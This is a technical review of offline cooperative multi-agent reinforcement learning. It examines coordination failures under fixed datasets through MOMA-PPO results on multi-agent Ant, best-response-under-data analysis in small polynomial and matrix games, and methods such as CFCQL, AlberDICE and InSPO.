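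Replacing the learned simulator with the true one raised MOMA-PPO's score with expert data and partial observation to 0.43 ± 0.06. This was still the lowest score among the four datasets, so errors in the learned simulator account for only part of the difficulty. Another likely cause is that practice always starts from a recorded situation and lasts only a few steps, which leaves agents with expert data little chance to learn how to recover from a wrong heading.

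### Is random data better than expert data?

Barde and colleagues conclude that broad coverage may matter more than good demonstrations when a task requires a team to adapt its behaviour, on the grounds that "methods fare better on random datasets than on expert ones". MOMA-PPO did better on random data only under partial observation, where it scored 0.42 with random data and 0.18 with expert data. Under full observation the order reverses, with 0.52 for random data and 1.49 for expert data. Every other method in the two tables shows the same reversal.

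Even under partial observation, the comparison makes random data look better than it is. The standard Ant task gives the robot 1 point for every step it stays upright, whether or not it moves. An ant that stood still for a full episode of 1,000 steps would therefore earn about 1,000 points, or 0.32 on the normalised scale. Four of the scores on random data are 0.31 with a standard error of 0.00, which suggests that those teams did little more than stand. One would expect this of a clone of random actions, because the agents always took their most probable action in the evaluation. For such a clone, that action is close to the average of all the random pushes, which is almost no push.

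Several methods do better with random data than with expert data, seemingly because the robot learns to stand still rather than to run in the wrong direction or fall. MOMA-PPO's score of 0.42 with random data is higher than the robot would get by standing still, so it probably reflects some useful movement. Its score of 0.18 with expert data is lower than the standing score.

A later experiment does not support a general rule either. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, reran MOMA-PPO on three other simulated robots under partial observation, again with D4RL data. Their scores are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations, on a scale where 100 is the reference expert:

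| | Cloning, random data | MOMA-PPO, random data | Cloning, expert data | MOMA-PPO, expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 3 agents | 3.2 ± 0.6 | 17.0 ± 2.5 | 37.4 ± 5.0 | 18.9 ± 3.0 |
| HalfCheetah, 3 agents | 2.3 ± 0.0 | 15.2 ± 0.3 | 5.6 ± 3.7 | 2.6 ± 0.8 |
| Walker2d, 2 agents | 1.5 ± 0.2 | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 106.0 ± 2.6 | 75.2 ± 14.7 |

MOMA-PPO did better with random data only on HalfCheetah. On all three expert datasets, plain cloning had the higher average, and on Walker2d the clones matched the expert despite their partial views. Xiong and colleagues gave every agent the torso readings and hid only the other agents' joints, so no agent had to steer for partners that could not see the robot's heading. This may explain the difference from Ant.

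### A gap without partners

With full observation, MOMA-PPO beat IQL on all four datasets, by 0.20 to 0.40. IQL used a single controller, so the gap cannot come from agents failing to agree on a strategy. Barde and colleagues infer that methods without a simulator, even fully centralised ones, cannot do strategy fine-tuning.

The inference does not follow, because a single controller has no partners to miscoordinate with. It chooses the movements of all eight joints together, like the learner that goes straight to (1,1) in the invented game. It must still make the limbs work together, but if that counted as fine-tuning, the term would mean finding a better joint action. Any robot with more than one joint has to do this, so the term would no longer describe a problem specific to teams.

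Ordinary offline policy improvement offers a simpler explanation. IQL's weighted cloning gives each recorded action the weight

exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

where V(s) is the value of the state, so that Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better the action is than usual, and β sets how strongly this counts. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) describes this step as selectively copying the good actions in a dataset. A policy trained in this way has little reason to try anything that the dataset lacks. MOMA-PPO's agents can try new movements in the simulator and keep those that work.

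The best recorded episodes fit this explanation. They scored 0.10 in the random dataset, 1.07 in medium, 1.34 in full-replay and 1.43 in expert. MOMA-PPO's average score exceeded the best episode's in every dataset. IQL's average was below the best episode's score on the medium, full-replay and expert datasets and only slightly above it on the random dataset, at 0.12.

Central control also lacked the clear advantage over separate learners that it should have had if partners were the main difficulty. Independent TD3+BC, with four learners and a separate critic for each, beat the single IQL controller on three datasets and came within 0.01 of it on the fourth. The choice of algorithm evidently mattered more here than the number of controllers. Barde and colleagues observe that central control matters less in Ant than it did for strategy agreement. They also suggest that learned simulators may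 generalise better than value networks when data are limited, which would help one agent as much as four.

The runs with the true simulator support the same conclusion. On random data with full observation, using the true simulator raised MOMA-PPO's score from 0.52 to 1.17. The agents could adapt to one another in both cases, so the 0.65 improvement came from better knowledge of how the robot moves.

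Training conditions also differed. MOMA-PPO's agents practised for roughly 200 million simulated steps, while the other methods made a million updates from recorded data. Barde and colleagues trained every method until its performance levelled off, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap. However, they tuned some methods much more than others. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues warn in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) that published offline scores are often not comparable, because they partly reflect how much each algorithm was tuned.

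Later results on multi-agent Ant also make it less likely that methods without a simulator are generally unable to fine-tune. In *Puzzle it Out*, Sijia Li, Xinran Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods with and without a simulator on several Ant datasets. On expert data, the best method with a simulator scored 2,064 and the best without one scored 2,053. On medium data, the method without a simulator was slightly ahead, by 1,457 to 1,441. The simulator helped more on medium-replay data, where the scores were 1,253 with it and 1,038 without. These results show that methods without a simulator can do about as well on some Ant data. They do not contradict MOMA-PPO's larger lead, because Li and colleagues' own simulator-based method, unlike MOMA-PPO, keeps its policy close to the data. Li and colleagues add that simulators have also improved offline learning for single agents, which have no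 partners.

### What would count as a fine-tuning failure

IQL is a single controller, so its shortfall cannot come from disagreement about strategy and must come from some other weakness. But the experiment cannot show whether teams also have difficulty fitting their behaviour together. Testing that would require a single controller trained with the same algorithm and in the same simulator as MOMA-PPO. If that controller scored no higher than the four agents, the agents would have lost nothing by acting separately, and MOMA-PPO's lead over IQL would be ordinary improvement.

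The closest comparison is between IQL and MAIQL, which use the same learning rule with one controller and four agents respectively. With full observation, MAIQL trailed IQL by 0.12 on medium data and 0.45 on full-replay data, but the two were almost equal on expert data. This pattern fits the invented game, since the partners in expert data are much like the ones an agent will end up with. Barde and colleagues similarly infer that coordination is harder to learn from varied data. However, MAIQL did better than IQL on random data, and MAIQL's score on full-replay data has a standard error of 0.21.

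MAIQL was also unstable, and Barde and colleagues had to replace a run on expert data that had collapsed. The cause may lie in its critic, which combines the agents' values using weights that another network learns. In *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) trained a related but more flexible critic on expert data from a two-agent Ant task, and its value estimates grew exponentially. Training stayed stable when each agent had a separate critic or when the agents' values were simply added. Some of MAIQL's deficit could therefore come from a numerical fault in value learning.

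Lee and colleagues also provide some evidence of a difficulty specific to teams. They compared IQL's weighted copying with the approach behind TD3+BC, which pushes each policy directly towards high-valued actions. The second approach can be better for a single agent, but in teams it often led to severe losses, whether the critic was central, additive or separate for each agent. A small departure that would do little harm on its own can upset the whole team's behaviour.

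This could be a failure of fine-tuning, in which each agent moves without allowing for its partners' moves. It could also be extrapolation error, if several small departures add up to a joint action that is absent from the critic's training data and that the critic overvalues. The pattern is also absent from the Ant results with full observation, where independent TD3+BC beat separate cloning on both medium and full-replay data.

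## Why both steps are said to need agents that adapt to one another

Online learners can adapt to one another because a change in one agent's policy changes the data its partners learn from next. A fixed dataset records how earlier agents behaved and stays the same as the learners change.

Hedman and colleagues argue that strategy agreement and strategy fine-tuning both need agents that adapt to one another, because each agent's update has to take account of what the whole team currently does. Training on a fixed dataset instead improves each policy in situations that the behaviour policy produced, while the team's eventual score depends on the situations that its own policies produce. They add that online learning solves both problems only under favourable conditions, such as enough exploration and stable training.

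The clearest support for this argument comes from small games in which the agents know the reward for every joint action. They have nothing to estimate, so any failure must come from how they update their policies, not from extrapolation error.

### Best response under data

Best response under data (BRUD) is an update in which an agent improves its action against partners' recorded actions instead of their current policies. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* analyses it for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action for a given observation. Let μᵢ be the policy of agent i, θᵢ the parameters that training adjusts, and Q a centralised critic. BRUD changes θᵢ in the direction

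∇J(θᵢ) = E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Q(**o**, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ)/∂aᵢ ], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

Here E is an average over the dataset, **o** contains all the agents' observations, and **a**₋ᵢ contains the recorded actions of every agent except i. For each record, the algorithm replaces agent i's action with the one its policy would choose now, and leaves the partners' actions unchanged. It then uses the critic to find which change in agent i's action would raise the value, and adjusts the policy in that direction. The algorithm would have to replace the partners' recorded actions too to respond to their current behaviour.

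MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), a widely used method designed for online learning, updates its actors in this way, and several offline methods have adopted the same update. IQL's weighted cloning also makes no use of the partners' current policies, though it is not strictly BRUD because it takes even the learning agent's own action from the records.

### Matching signs

In the sign-agreement game, agent 1 chooses a number x, agent 2 chooses a number y, and the team earns

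R = xy

The team does well if both numbers are large and have the same sign. There are therefore two good strategies, both positive or both negative, and the agents must agree on one. Raising x changes the reward at the rate y, and raising y changes it at the rate x, so the true gradient, the direction in which the reward rises fastest, is

∇R = (y, x)

Agent 1 should raise its number when agent 2's is positive and lower it when agent 2's is negative. Under BRUD, each agent uses its partner's average in the records, written x̄ or ȳ, instead of its partner's current number:

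∇J = (ȳ, x̄)

Since these averages never change, the team moves in the same direction from every starting point, whatever the two agents are currently doing.

BRUD does much less harm online. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* shows this by training MADDPG online with different sizes of replay buffer, which stores recent interactions for training and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. With the smallest buffer, the recorded actions were close to the agents' current ones, and the team took the best route, first towards (0,0) and then into the region where both numbers are positive. Larger buffers held more outdated actions, and the team took increasingly roundabout routes. It still always reached high rewards, because fresh data eventually replaced or outweighed the old.

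In the offline experiment, the recorded numbers were drawn at random from between −1 and 1, so they covered the whole range of joint actions. By chance, their averages were x̄ = −0.02 and ȳ = 0.04. Because the dataset was fixed, the BRUD gradient stayed at (0.04, −0.02), so agent 1 kept raising its number and agent 2 kept lowering its own. Teams from three different starting points all moved toward the region where x is positive and y is negative, which makes the reward negative. Hedman and colleagues restrict the numbers to between −1 and 1, so this path would end at (1, −1), the worst joint action in the game.

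More data of this kind would not help. If both agents' recorded numbers are spread evenly around zero, their averages have opposite signs about half the time, however large the dataset is. A larger dataset brings the averages closer to zero, which slows the agents down. When the averages share a sign, the team ends at (1,1) or (−1,−1) and earns the full reward, although neither agent has responded to the other. A good score in this game is therefore weak evidence that a method can coordinate.

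The action-agreement game rewards closeness instead of size:

R = −(x − y)²

Any pair of equal numbers is optimal. Under BRUD, each agent moves to its partner's recorded average, so the team ends at (ȳ, x̄). If the recorded averages are 0.3 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2, the agents swap them and stay as far apart as before. If they started from 0.3 and 0.5 and followed the true gradient in small steps, they would meet at 0.4.

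These failures come from the interaction between the two numbers. If the reward were x + y, each agent would do best to raise its number whatever its partner did, and BRUD would give the true gradient with any dataset.

### Two peaks and two kinds of failure

A game called Twin Peaks can produce failures of agreement and of fine-tuning separately. With the constants that both papers use in their experiments, its reward is

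R = −(x² + y²) − 4(xy)² + 5xy

The two optimal joint actions are x = y = 0.612 and x = y = −0.612, and both earn 0.5625. To find where BRUD leads, take the rate at which the reward changes with x:

−2x − 8xy² + 5y

BRUD averages this over the recorded values of y. The average of y² is ȳ² + σ², where σ is the standard deviation of agent 2's recorded numbers. Agent 1 stops changing when the averaged rate is zero, which happens at

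x* = 5ȳ / (2 + 8(ȳ² + σ²))

Agent 2's stopping point has the same form but uses agent 1's average and standard deviation. The dataset alone therefore determines where both agents stop, regardless of where they start.

If the records centre on zero, both agents stop at 0 and the team earns nothing, however large or varied the dataset is. This can happen even when every record is perfect. Suppose half the recorded teams played (0.612, 0.612) and the other half (−0.612, −0.612). Every record earns 0.5625, but both averages are zero, so the new team plays (0,0).

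Now suppose both agents' records centre on the positive peak, 0.612, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each agent stops at about 0.437, and the team earns about 0.43. The agents have solved strategy agreement, since they chose the same peak, but they have failed at fine-tuning because they are badly calibrated and lose about a quarter of the available reward.

In the final case, the standard deviation is the same, but agent 1's records centre on −0.612 and agent 2's on 0.612. Each agent takes the sign of its partner's average, so agent 1 stops at 0.437 and agent 2 at −0.437. The agents fail to agree on a peak, and the team earns about −1.49, much less than the 0 it would get if both played 0.

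### Why wider coverage can hurt

In single-agent offline learning, more varied data usually makes value estimates more reliable. In Twin Peaks the values are already exact, and varied data makes the result worse. The table gives the outcome when both agents' records centre on 0.612, calculated from the formula above:

| Standard deviation of the records | Each agent's final number | Team's reward |
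|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.612 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.557 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.437 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.02 |

This happens because of two terms in the reward. The term 5xy rewards a large x by an amount that depends on the average of y, and the term −4(xy)² penalizes a large x by an amount that depends on the average of y². Spreading out the partner's recorded numbers raises the average of y² without changing the average of y, so agent 1 becomes cautious, as if its partner might still play any of the extreme numbers in the records. But its actual partner has also become cautious and plays none of them.

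An off-centre dataset can sometimes compensate, but with these constants the formula gives the exact positive optimum only if the recorded average is between about 0.41 and 0.61 and the standard deviation is at most about 0.10.

The calibration error disappears once the agents respond to each other. If both start at 0.437 and each repeatedly chooses its best response to the other's current number, they move to 0.619, then 0.611, and soon settle at 0.612.

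Agents can each respond to what the other is doing now and still fail to agree, so they also need to adapt in a suitable way. If the agents instead start at 0.437 and −0.437 and both jump to their best answers at the same moment, agent 1 goes to −0.619 and agent 2 to 0.619. They swap signs again on every later round and never agree. Small steps along the true gradient avoid this problem because they shrink the difference between the two numbers and amplify any slight lean they share. Taking turns also works, since the second agent to move can match the sign the first has just chosen.

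The games leave out much of what makes real tasks difficult, since they have two agents, one step and no observations, and the learners know the rewards. In a longer task, the situation may reveal which strategy the team is following, as the position of the arm did in Reacher. The recorded partners in that situation will then mostly be following the same strategy, so their average will be a better guide. Critics in longer tasks can also carry some information about partners' current behaviour. For example, MADDPG's critic uses recent versions of all the agents' policies to estimate the value of the next state, even though the actor update uses recorded partners.

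### Is the problem a lack of interaction?

Barde and colleagues attribute the coordination problem to the absence of interactions during learning and write that it "is not a centralization issue". Hedman and colleagues likewise say that offline teams lack co-adaptation, not centralised information. The games support this in one respect. BRUD fails in Twin Peaks even though every agent has the exact reward function, which is as much information as any centralised critic could supply.

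But sharing information is different from making decisions jointly. In the Iterated Coordination Game, a central controller scored perfectly on all three of Barde and colleagues' datasets without any new interaction. In Twin Peaks, a single learner that chose x and y together could go straight to one of the peaks without any data, because it knows the reward. These cases suggest that fixed data causes the failure only when the agents also update separately.

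As with Boutilier's conventions, a trainer could pick one of the two peaks by any rule, train each agent to play its part, and then let the agents act without central control. Barde and colleagues recognise that central control avoids the problem of strategy agreement, and they treat its score as an upper limit for separate agents. Their experiment therefore shows that separate actors with a shared critic can fail to agree, but not that agreement requires interaction.

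One reply is that agents with partial views may be unable to carry out a central controller's choices. In another invented game, a light is red or green with equal probability, and only agent 1 can see it. Each agent presses a red, green or blue button. The team earns 1 if both press the colour of the light, 0.7 if both press blue, and 0 otherwise. A controller that sees the light can always earn 1, but agent 2 cannot follow that plan because it cannot see the light. If agent 2 guesses the colour, the team averages 0.5, so the agents do better by always pressing blue.

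The trainer therefore has to choose among policies that each agent can follow given what it sees. The same difficulty arises in Ant with partial observation, where three of the agents cannot see the robot's heading and so cannot follow a plan in which all four legs correct it. A trainer with a correct model could still search for suitable policies without letting the agents interact. This search is quick in the button game, but larger problems have too many possible policies to search exactly. Letting the agents practise together in a simulator is one practical way to look for good ones.

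Another reply is that the trainer rarely has an accurate critic, so a search for the joint action with the highest estimated value tends to find one whose value is overestimated. *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Qu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this in a task with five agents, three states and three actions per agent. The dataset contained 1,000 records, all with rewards above 80 per cent of the maximum. Although each state has only 243 joint actions, QMIX, a value-decomposition method with no offline safeguards, produced value estimates that grew exponentially, and its policy performed poorly.

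The central controller in the coordination game did not have this difficulty because its data included all four joint actions. It also used IQL, which avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions. Its perfect scores show that central choice can replace interaction when the critic is accurate and the agents can carry out the choice. Both replies are practical objections to relying on central choice in other tasks, and neither establishes how often large tasks meet those two conditions.

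### Why not ask the critic about the current partners?

Putting every agent's current action into the critic seems an obvious remedy for BRUD. In the games above, this would give the true gradient without new data. The agents would also be co-adapting, because each agent's update would respond to what its partners do now. Co-adaptation therefore does not strictly require interaction with the environment, as long as the critic is reliable.

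*FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) tested this remedy online. In its simplest game, two agents start near (0,0), and the reward rises along a narrow path to (1,1). Everywhere else they receive a small penalty that grows with distance from the start. MADDPG soon got stuck at a poor solution. When its partner's stored actions are scattered, an agent that moves away from the start will usually leave the path, so staying put looks better. MADDPG reliably found the optimum when it used the agents' current policies instead of the stored actions.

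The results were less consistent in larger tasks. In battles from the video game StarCraft II, the change clearly improved MADDPG on a map with two agents, but neither version learned anything useful on a harder map with more agents. There the change helped only when Peng and colleagues also built the critic from one value estimate per agent. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning a single large critic for many agents. Even online, how much current policies help depends on how well the critic evaluates them.

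Offline, the critic has to evaluate joint actions that may be far from anything in the data. In the earlier example of five agents with ten actions each, changing one agent's action in a recorded joint action can produce at most 45 others, counting every choice of agent, while letting all five change at once can produce any of the other 99,999. BRUD changes only one agent's action at a time, which keeps the critic closer to its training data. This is BRUD's main advantage offline and makes it hard to give up.

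Shao and colleagues' method, CFCQL, is built around this advantage. It extends CQL, which keeps a critic's estimates conservative by lowering the values of actions the new policy favours, relative to the values of actions in the data. CFCQL applies this correction to one agent's new actions at a time, keeping the partners' actions as recorded, and its actors use the same combination of new and recorded actions. The critic therefore receives no such correction for cases where all the agents depart from the recorded actions at once.

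Shao and colleagues tested what happens when the actors rely on the critic in those cases anyway, using HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose joints are divided among several agents. The table compares the two versions of CFCQL with MACQL, which applies CQL's penalty to the whole joint action. Scores are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | CFCQL with current partners | CFCQL with recorded partners | MACQL |
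|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9 ± 9.2 | 39.7 ± 4.0 | 5.3 ± 0.5 |
| Medium-replay | 43.5 ± 5.6 | 59.5 ± 8.2 | 36.7 ± 7.1 |
| Medium | 43.8 ± 7.8 | 80.5 ± 9.6 | 51.5 ± 26.7 |
| Expert | 3.7 ± 3.1 | 118.5 ± 4.9 | 50.1 ± 20.1 |

Using current partners lowered the average on every dataset and ruined the team's performance on expert data. Expert data covers the narrowest range of behaviour, so agents that depart from it together are the most likely to choose actions the critic was not trained on. Shao and colleagues call the version with current partners "MADDPG's" update, which is confusing because Peng and colleagues and Amato both describe MADDPG as using stored partner actions.

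The comparison also puts updates based on partners' current policies at a greater disadvantage than it may appear. CFCQL's critic was trained to be cautious only about departures by one agent, so it was unprepared to evaluate the actions these updates considered. The collapse to 3.7 shows how far performance can fall when the actor's update changes but the critic's training stays the same, though it does not prove that every update based on current policies must fail offline.

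Making the critic cautious about all joint departures creates a different problem, because the penalty can grow so fast with the number of agents that it rules out useful changes along with dangerous ones. Suppose each agent's new policy always takes an action that the agent took in half the records. In Shao and colleagues' analysis, the measure of departure that sets the strength of MACQL's penalty is then 2ⁿ − 1 for n agents, which is 31 for five agents and 1,023 for ten. The corresponding measure for CFCQL is 1 for any number of agents.

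CFCQL's safer update is still a form of BRUD, so it is still vulnerable to the miscoordination found in the polynomial games. Two later methods are designed to keep the benefit of recorded actions while making them more relevant to the current team. PJAP (proximal joint-action prioritisation) trains more often on records that resemble the agents' current behaviour, while CODA generates new records that resemble it. Each method fixes the Twin Peaks failures on which it was tested.

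## Updating agents one at a time

BRUD fails because agents respond to what their partners used to do. Responding to partners' current policies can also fail if all the agents update simultaneously, because each response is out of date as soon as it takes effect. Sequential methods update one agent while holding the others fixed, then let the next agent respond to the updated policy.

*Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the three-record XOR dataset, which holds (A,A), (A,B) and (B,A). Both agents mostly played A in these records, so suppose both new policies start by playing A. If the agents update simultaneously, each switches to B because B would earn 1 if its partner kept playing A. With both playing B, the team earns 0, and at the next update both agents switch back to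 A.

If agent 1 updates first, it switches to B as before, but agent 2 then updates in response to that switch. Against B, playing A earns 1 and playing B earns 0, so agent 2 keeps playing A. The team plays (B,A), and neither agent has a reason to change.

Taking turns also breaks an exact tie. If agent 2 plays A half the time, both of agent 1's actions are worth ½ and it can pick either. Once it has picked one, the other action is clearly better for agent 2. The update order therefore serves the same purpose as one of Boutilier's conventions, without requiring the designer to identify the optima beforehand.

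Updating agents one at a time also helps with strategy fine-tuning. In the invented game with a single peak at (1,1), agents that take turns keep approaching the peak, whereas under BRUD they both stop at 0.5.

All of this assumes that the agents know the rewards. Offline, an agent has to estimate how well its actions would work with its partners' new policies from records of partners that behaved differently.

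### AlberDICE: a best response from old records

AlberDICE, the method of Matsunaga and colleagues, starts by fixing the policies of every agent except one. Agent i then faces a single-agent problem, in which the reward for an action is an average over what its partners would now do:

r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(**a**₋ᵢ | s) r(s, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over the partners' possible actions, and the same averaging gives the probabilities of the next state.

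The method then looks for agent i's best response, the policy that does best against these fixed partners. It describes a policy by dᵢ(s, aᵢ), the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action aᵢ, with later steps counting for less. The best response maximises

Σ dᵢ(s, aᵢ) π₋ᵢ(**a**₋ᵢ | s) r(s, **a**) − α KL(dᵢπ₋ᵢ ‖ d^D)

The first term is the team's reward. The second, with strength set by α, penalizes departures from d^D, the frequencies of states and joint actions in the dataset. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) when outcomes follow p. A constraint requires the shares of time to match how often the starting conditions and the team's earlier actions lead to each state. The reward and the constraint are linear in dᵢ, so this is a linear program with an added penalty.

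The penalty applies to joint actions, which matters for strategy agreement. Suppose the data contain (A,B) and (B,A) equally often and agent 2 now plays B. If agent 1 plays A, the joint action makes up half the data and the penalty is α log 2, or about 0.69α. If agent 1 plays B, the joint action never occurs in the data and the penalty is infinite. Separate penalties on each agent would be the same in both cases, because each agent played A and B equally often in the data.

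To solve the program from data, Matsunaga and colleagues introduce a number νᵢ(s) for each state, which works much like the state's value. For each record they compute

êᵢ = r − α log(π₋ᵢ(**a**₋ᵢ | s) / π^D₋ᵢ(**a**₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ)) + γνᵢ(s′) − νᵢ(s)

where π^D₋ᵢ is a model of how the recorded partners acted when agent i took aᵢ. The best response should take the recorded action more or less often than the data do, by a factor of exp(êᵢ/α − 1). Since νᵢ depends only on the state, this step needs neither value decomposition nor an estimated value for any unrecorded joint action.

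The records still show the old partners, so AlberDICE reweights them. Each record gets the weight

ρᵢ = π₋ᵢ(**a**₋ᵢ | s) / π^D₋ᵢ(**a**₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ)

which is high if the current partners are likely to do what the recorded partners did. The algorithm draws its training records in proportion to these weights.

In the three-record XOR dataset, suppose agent 2 currently plays A. The record (A,B) gets a weight of 0, because agent 2 would no longer play B. The record (A,A) gets 2, because agent 2 played A in only half the records where agent 1 played A, and (B,A) gets 1. In the records that still have weight, the reward was 0 when agent 1 played A and 1 when it played B, so agent 1 switches to B. When agent 2 updates next, only (B,A) has any weight, so agent 2 keeps playing A, and neither agent has had to guess the value of (B,B), which isn't in the dataset.

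Reweighting thus addresses the dilemma that CFCQL illustrated, in which partners' current actions lead the critic away from its data and their recorded actions are out of date. AlberDICE uses the recorded actions, but only where they resemble the current ones. This helps with both agreement and fine-tuning, because each agent adjusts to what its partners do now.

This approach needs more data. Suppose a team of ten has deterministic new policies, and each partner's recorded action matches its new policy in half the records, independently of the others. Then only one record in 512 matches all nine partners. The recorded combinations of actions also limit how far a team can fine-tune, because reweighting cannot create a record of a movement that nobody tried.

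Other offline methods change one agent's action at a time without this check. In SPaCQL, Jin and Montana estimate the value of the next step by replacing the actions of one agent, two agents and so on up to the whole team. They give less weight to replacements on which several critics disagree. But each actor updates against its partners' recorded actions, so the method remains a form of BRUD.

### What convergence to a Nash policy guarantees

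Matsunaga and colleagues prove that AlberDICE converges to a Nash policy, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. The proof rests on the joint penalty. Subtracting it from the reward gives

r̃(s, **a**) = r(s, **a**) − α log(d^π(s)π(**a** | s) / d^D(s, **a**))

where d^π(s) is the share of time the team spends in state s. This modified reward is the same for every agent, so an update that helps one agent raises the score of the whole team. The score has an upper limit, and the updates eventually reach a point where no agent can raise it alone.

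The theorem covers tasks small enough to list every state and action, and it assumes that each agent solves its optimization problem exactly. In practice, AlberDICE uses neural networks and gives each agent a single gradient step before moving to the next. The guarantee also applies to the modified reward, so a strong penalty can make a policy stable even though an agent could earn more of the original reward by changing its behavior.

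A more basic limitation is that a Nash policy can be a poor one. In XOR without a penalty, two agents that each play A half the time have a Nash policy, because neither can do better than ½ by changing alone, even though they haven't agreed on a strategy. Learners are unlikely to stay at this policy, but the definition of a Nash policy allows it.

Fine-tuning can stop early in the same way. Two people carrying a table slowly may both prefer a faster pace, but if only one speeds up, the table becomes harder to carry. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, Anand and Karmarkar (2026) prove a similar convergence result for a coordinator and a large group of identical agents that take turns learning, though not from a fixed dataset. They describe the end point as a local optimum.

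Matsunaga and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point determines which Nash policy AlberDICE reaches. They add that learners tend to reach good equilibria from a wider range of starting points than bad ones. In a small game, however, this tendency can fail badly.

### The three-equilibrium game

Liu and colleagues use a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
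|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 5 | −20 | −20 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −20 | 10 | −20 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −20 | −20 | 20 |

All three matching pairs are Nash equilibria, since an agent that switches actions on its own earns −20. Suppose the recorded agents each played A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% each. Against such a partner, A has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, compared with −17 for B and 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 20 = −16 for C. Agent 1 therefore chooses A, which gives agent 2 even more reason to choose A, and the team stays at the worst of the three equilibria.

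If the partner plays C with probability q and A otherwise, the expected reward is 5 − 25q for playing A and 40q − 20 for playing C. C is better only when q exceeds 5/13, or about 38%. Neither agent will switch to C until the other plays it that often, so updating them one at a time cannot move both to C.

The better choice, (C,C), appears in about 1% of the records, where it earns 20, so a central controller comparing joint actions could pick it. In a balanced dataset, each agent plays each action a third of the time. Separate agents then find (C,C) too, because C is worth −6.7, compared with −10 for B and −11.7 for A.

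The experiments match these calculations. AlberDICE, OMAR, CFCQL and OMIGA (an offline method that uses value decomposition) all scored 20 on the balanced dataset and 5 on the imbalanced one. Only InSPO, Liu and colleagues' own method, scored 20 on both.

### InSPO: sequential updates with entropy

InSPO stands for in-sample sequential policy optimisation. Each round, it puts the agents in a random order and updates them in turn. Let Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) be the expected return from agent i's action, averaged over its partners' choices. Partners that have already updated in this round follow their new policies, and the rest follow their old ones. Leaving entropy aside for now, agent i looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises the average of

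Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − α log(πᵢ(aᵢ | s) / bᵢ(aᵢ | s))

where bᵢ is agent i's behaviour policy, which InSPO estimates by cloning. This problem has an exact solution:

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ bᵢ(aᵢ | s) exp(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)/α)

The new policy multiplies each action's recorded probability by a factor that grows with the action's value. An action that agent i never took therefore keeps its recorded probability of 0. InSPO fits a network to this solution by weighted cloning, much as IQL does, so the policy update uses only recorded actions. This keeps value estimates reliable, but by itself it doesn't help with agreement or fine-tuning, which depend on Qᵢ because it accounts for the partners' latest policies.

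AlberDICE, by contrast, trains its final policy on actions that the new policy selects. Liu and colleagues argue that this could bring back out-of-distribution joint actions. But their own penalty, unlike AlberDICE's, treats the behaviour policy as a product of separate policies, so when the data contains equal numbers of (A,B) and (B,A), it fails to penalise (B,B) more than (A,B).

InSPO compensates for this by reweighting records, as AlberDICE does. If agent 2 now plays B, only (A,B) keeps any weight, and agent 1 learns to play A. With many agents, however, these weights become extreme, so InSPO takes the (N − 1)th root of each, where N is the number of agents. If nine partners together make a record 512 times less likely, its weight then falls only by half. This keeps more data in use, but it also restores some weight to records of partners' outdated behavior.

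To escape poor equilibria, InSPO adds a reward for entropy, a measure of randomness equal to −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ and highest when a policy gives every action the same probability. If τ is the strength of this reward, the solution becomes

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ bᵢ(aᵢ | s)^(α/(α+τ)) × exp(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)/(α+τ))

Raising τ shrinks the exponent on bᵢ towards 0, so the recorded frequencies matter less. It also makes differences in value matter less, so the agent keeps trying actions that currently look bad.

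Consider α = 1 in the three-equilibrium game with the imbalanced data. Without entropy, the first agent to update plays A almost every time. With τ = 9, the formula gives A a probability of 76%, and the next agent to update plays A 73% of the time. As A becomes less common, C becomes less risky. C overtakes A at about the eleventh update, and both agents end up playing C about 95% of the time. With τ = 4, the first agent already plays A 95% of the time, and the team never switches away from A.

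Entropy helps the agents agree on a better strategy, and without it the method stayed at (A,A). But entropy also interferes with fine-tuning. Two agents that each play C 95% of the time still choose different actions in about one round in ten, and average about 16 instead of 20. InSPO therefore reduces τ during training. Liu and colleagues chose its starting value from 0, 5 and 10.

Whether this remedy works also depends on the payoffs. It leads the team to (C,C) here because C is the best reply to a partner that plays all three actions equally often. If every mismatch involving C had a payoff of −40 instead of −20, C would be the worst reply, with an average payoff of −20, compared with −16.7 for B and −18.3 for A. Making the policies more random would no longer lead the team to (C,C), even though (C,C) would still be the best joint action.

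Liu and colleagues prove that InSPO converges to a quantal response equilibrium in tasks small enough to list every state and action. There, each agent favours actions with higher expected returns but keeps some probability on the others, and the expected returns account for its partners doing the same. For InSPO, this means no agent can improve the team's score alone once the score includes the penalty and the entropy reward. As with AlberDICE, the theorem does not identify which equilibrium the team will reach.

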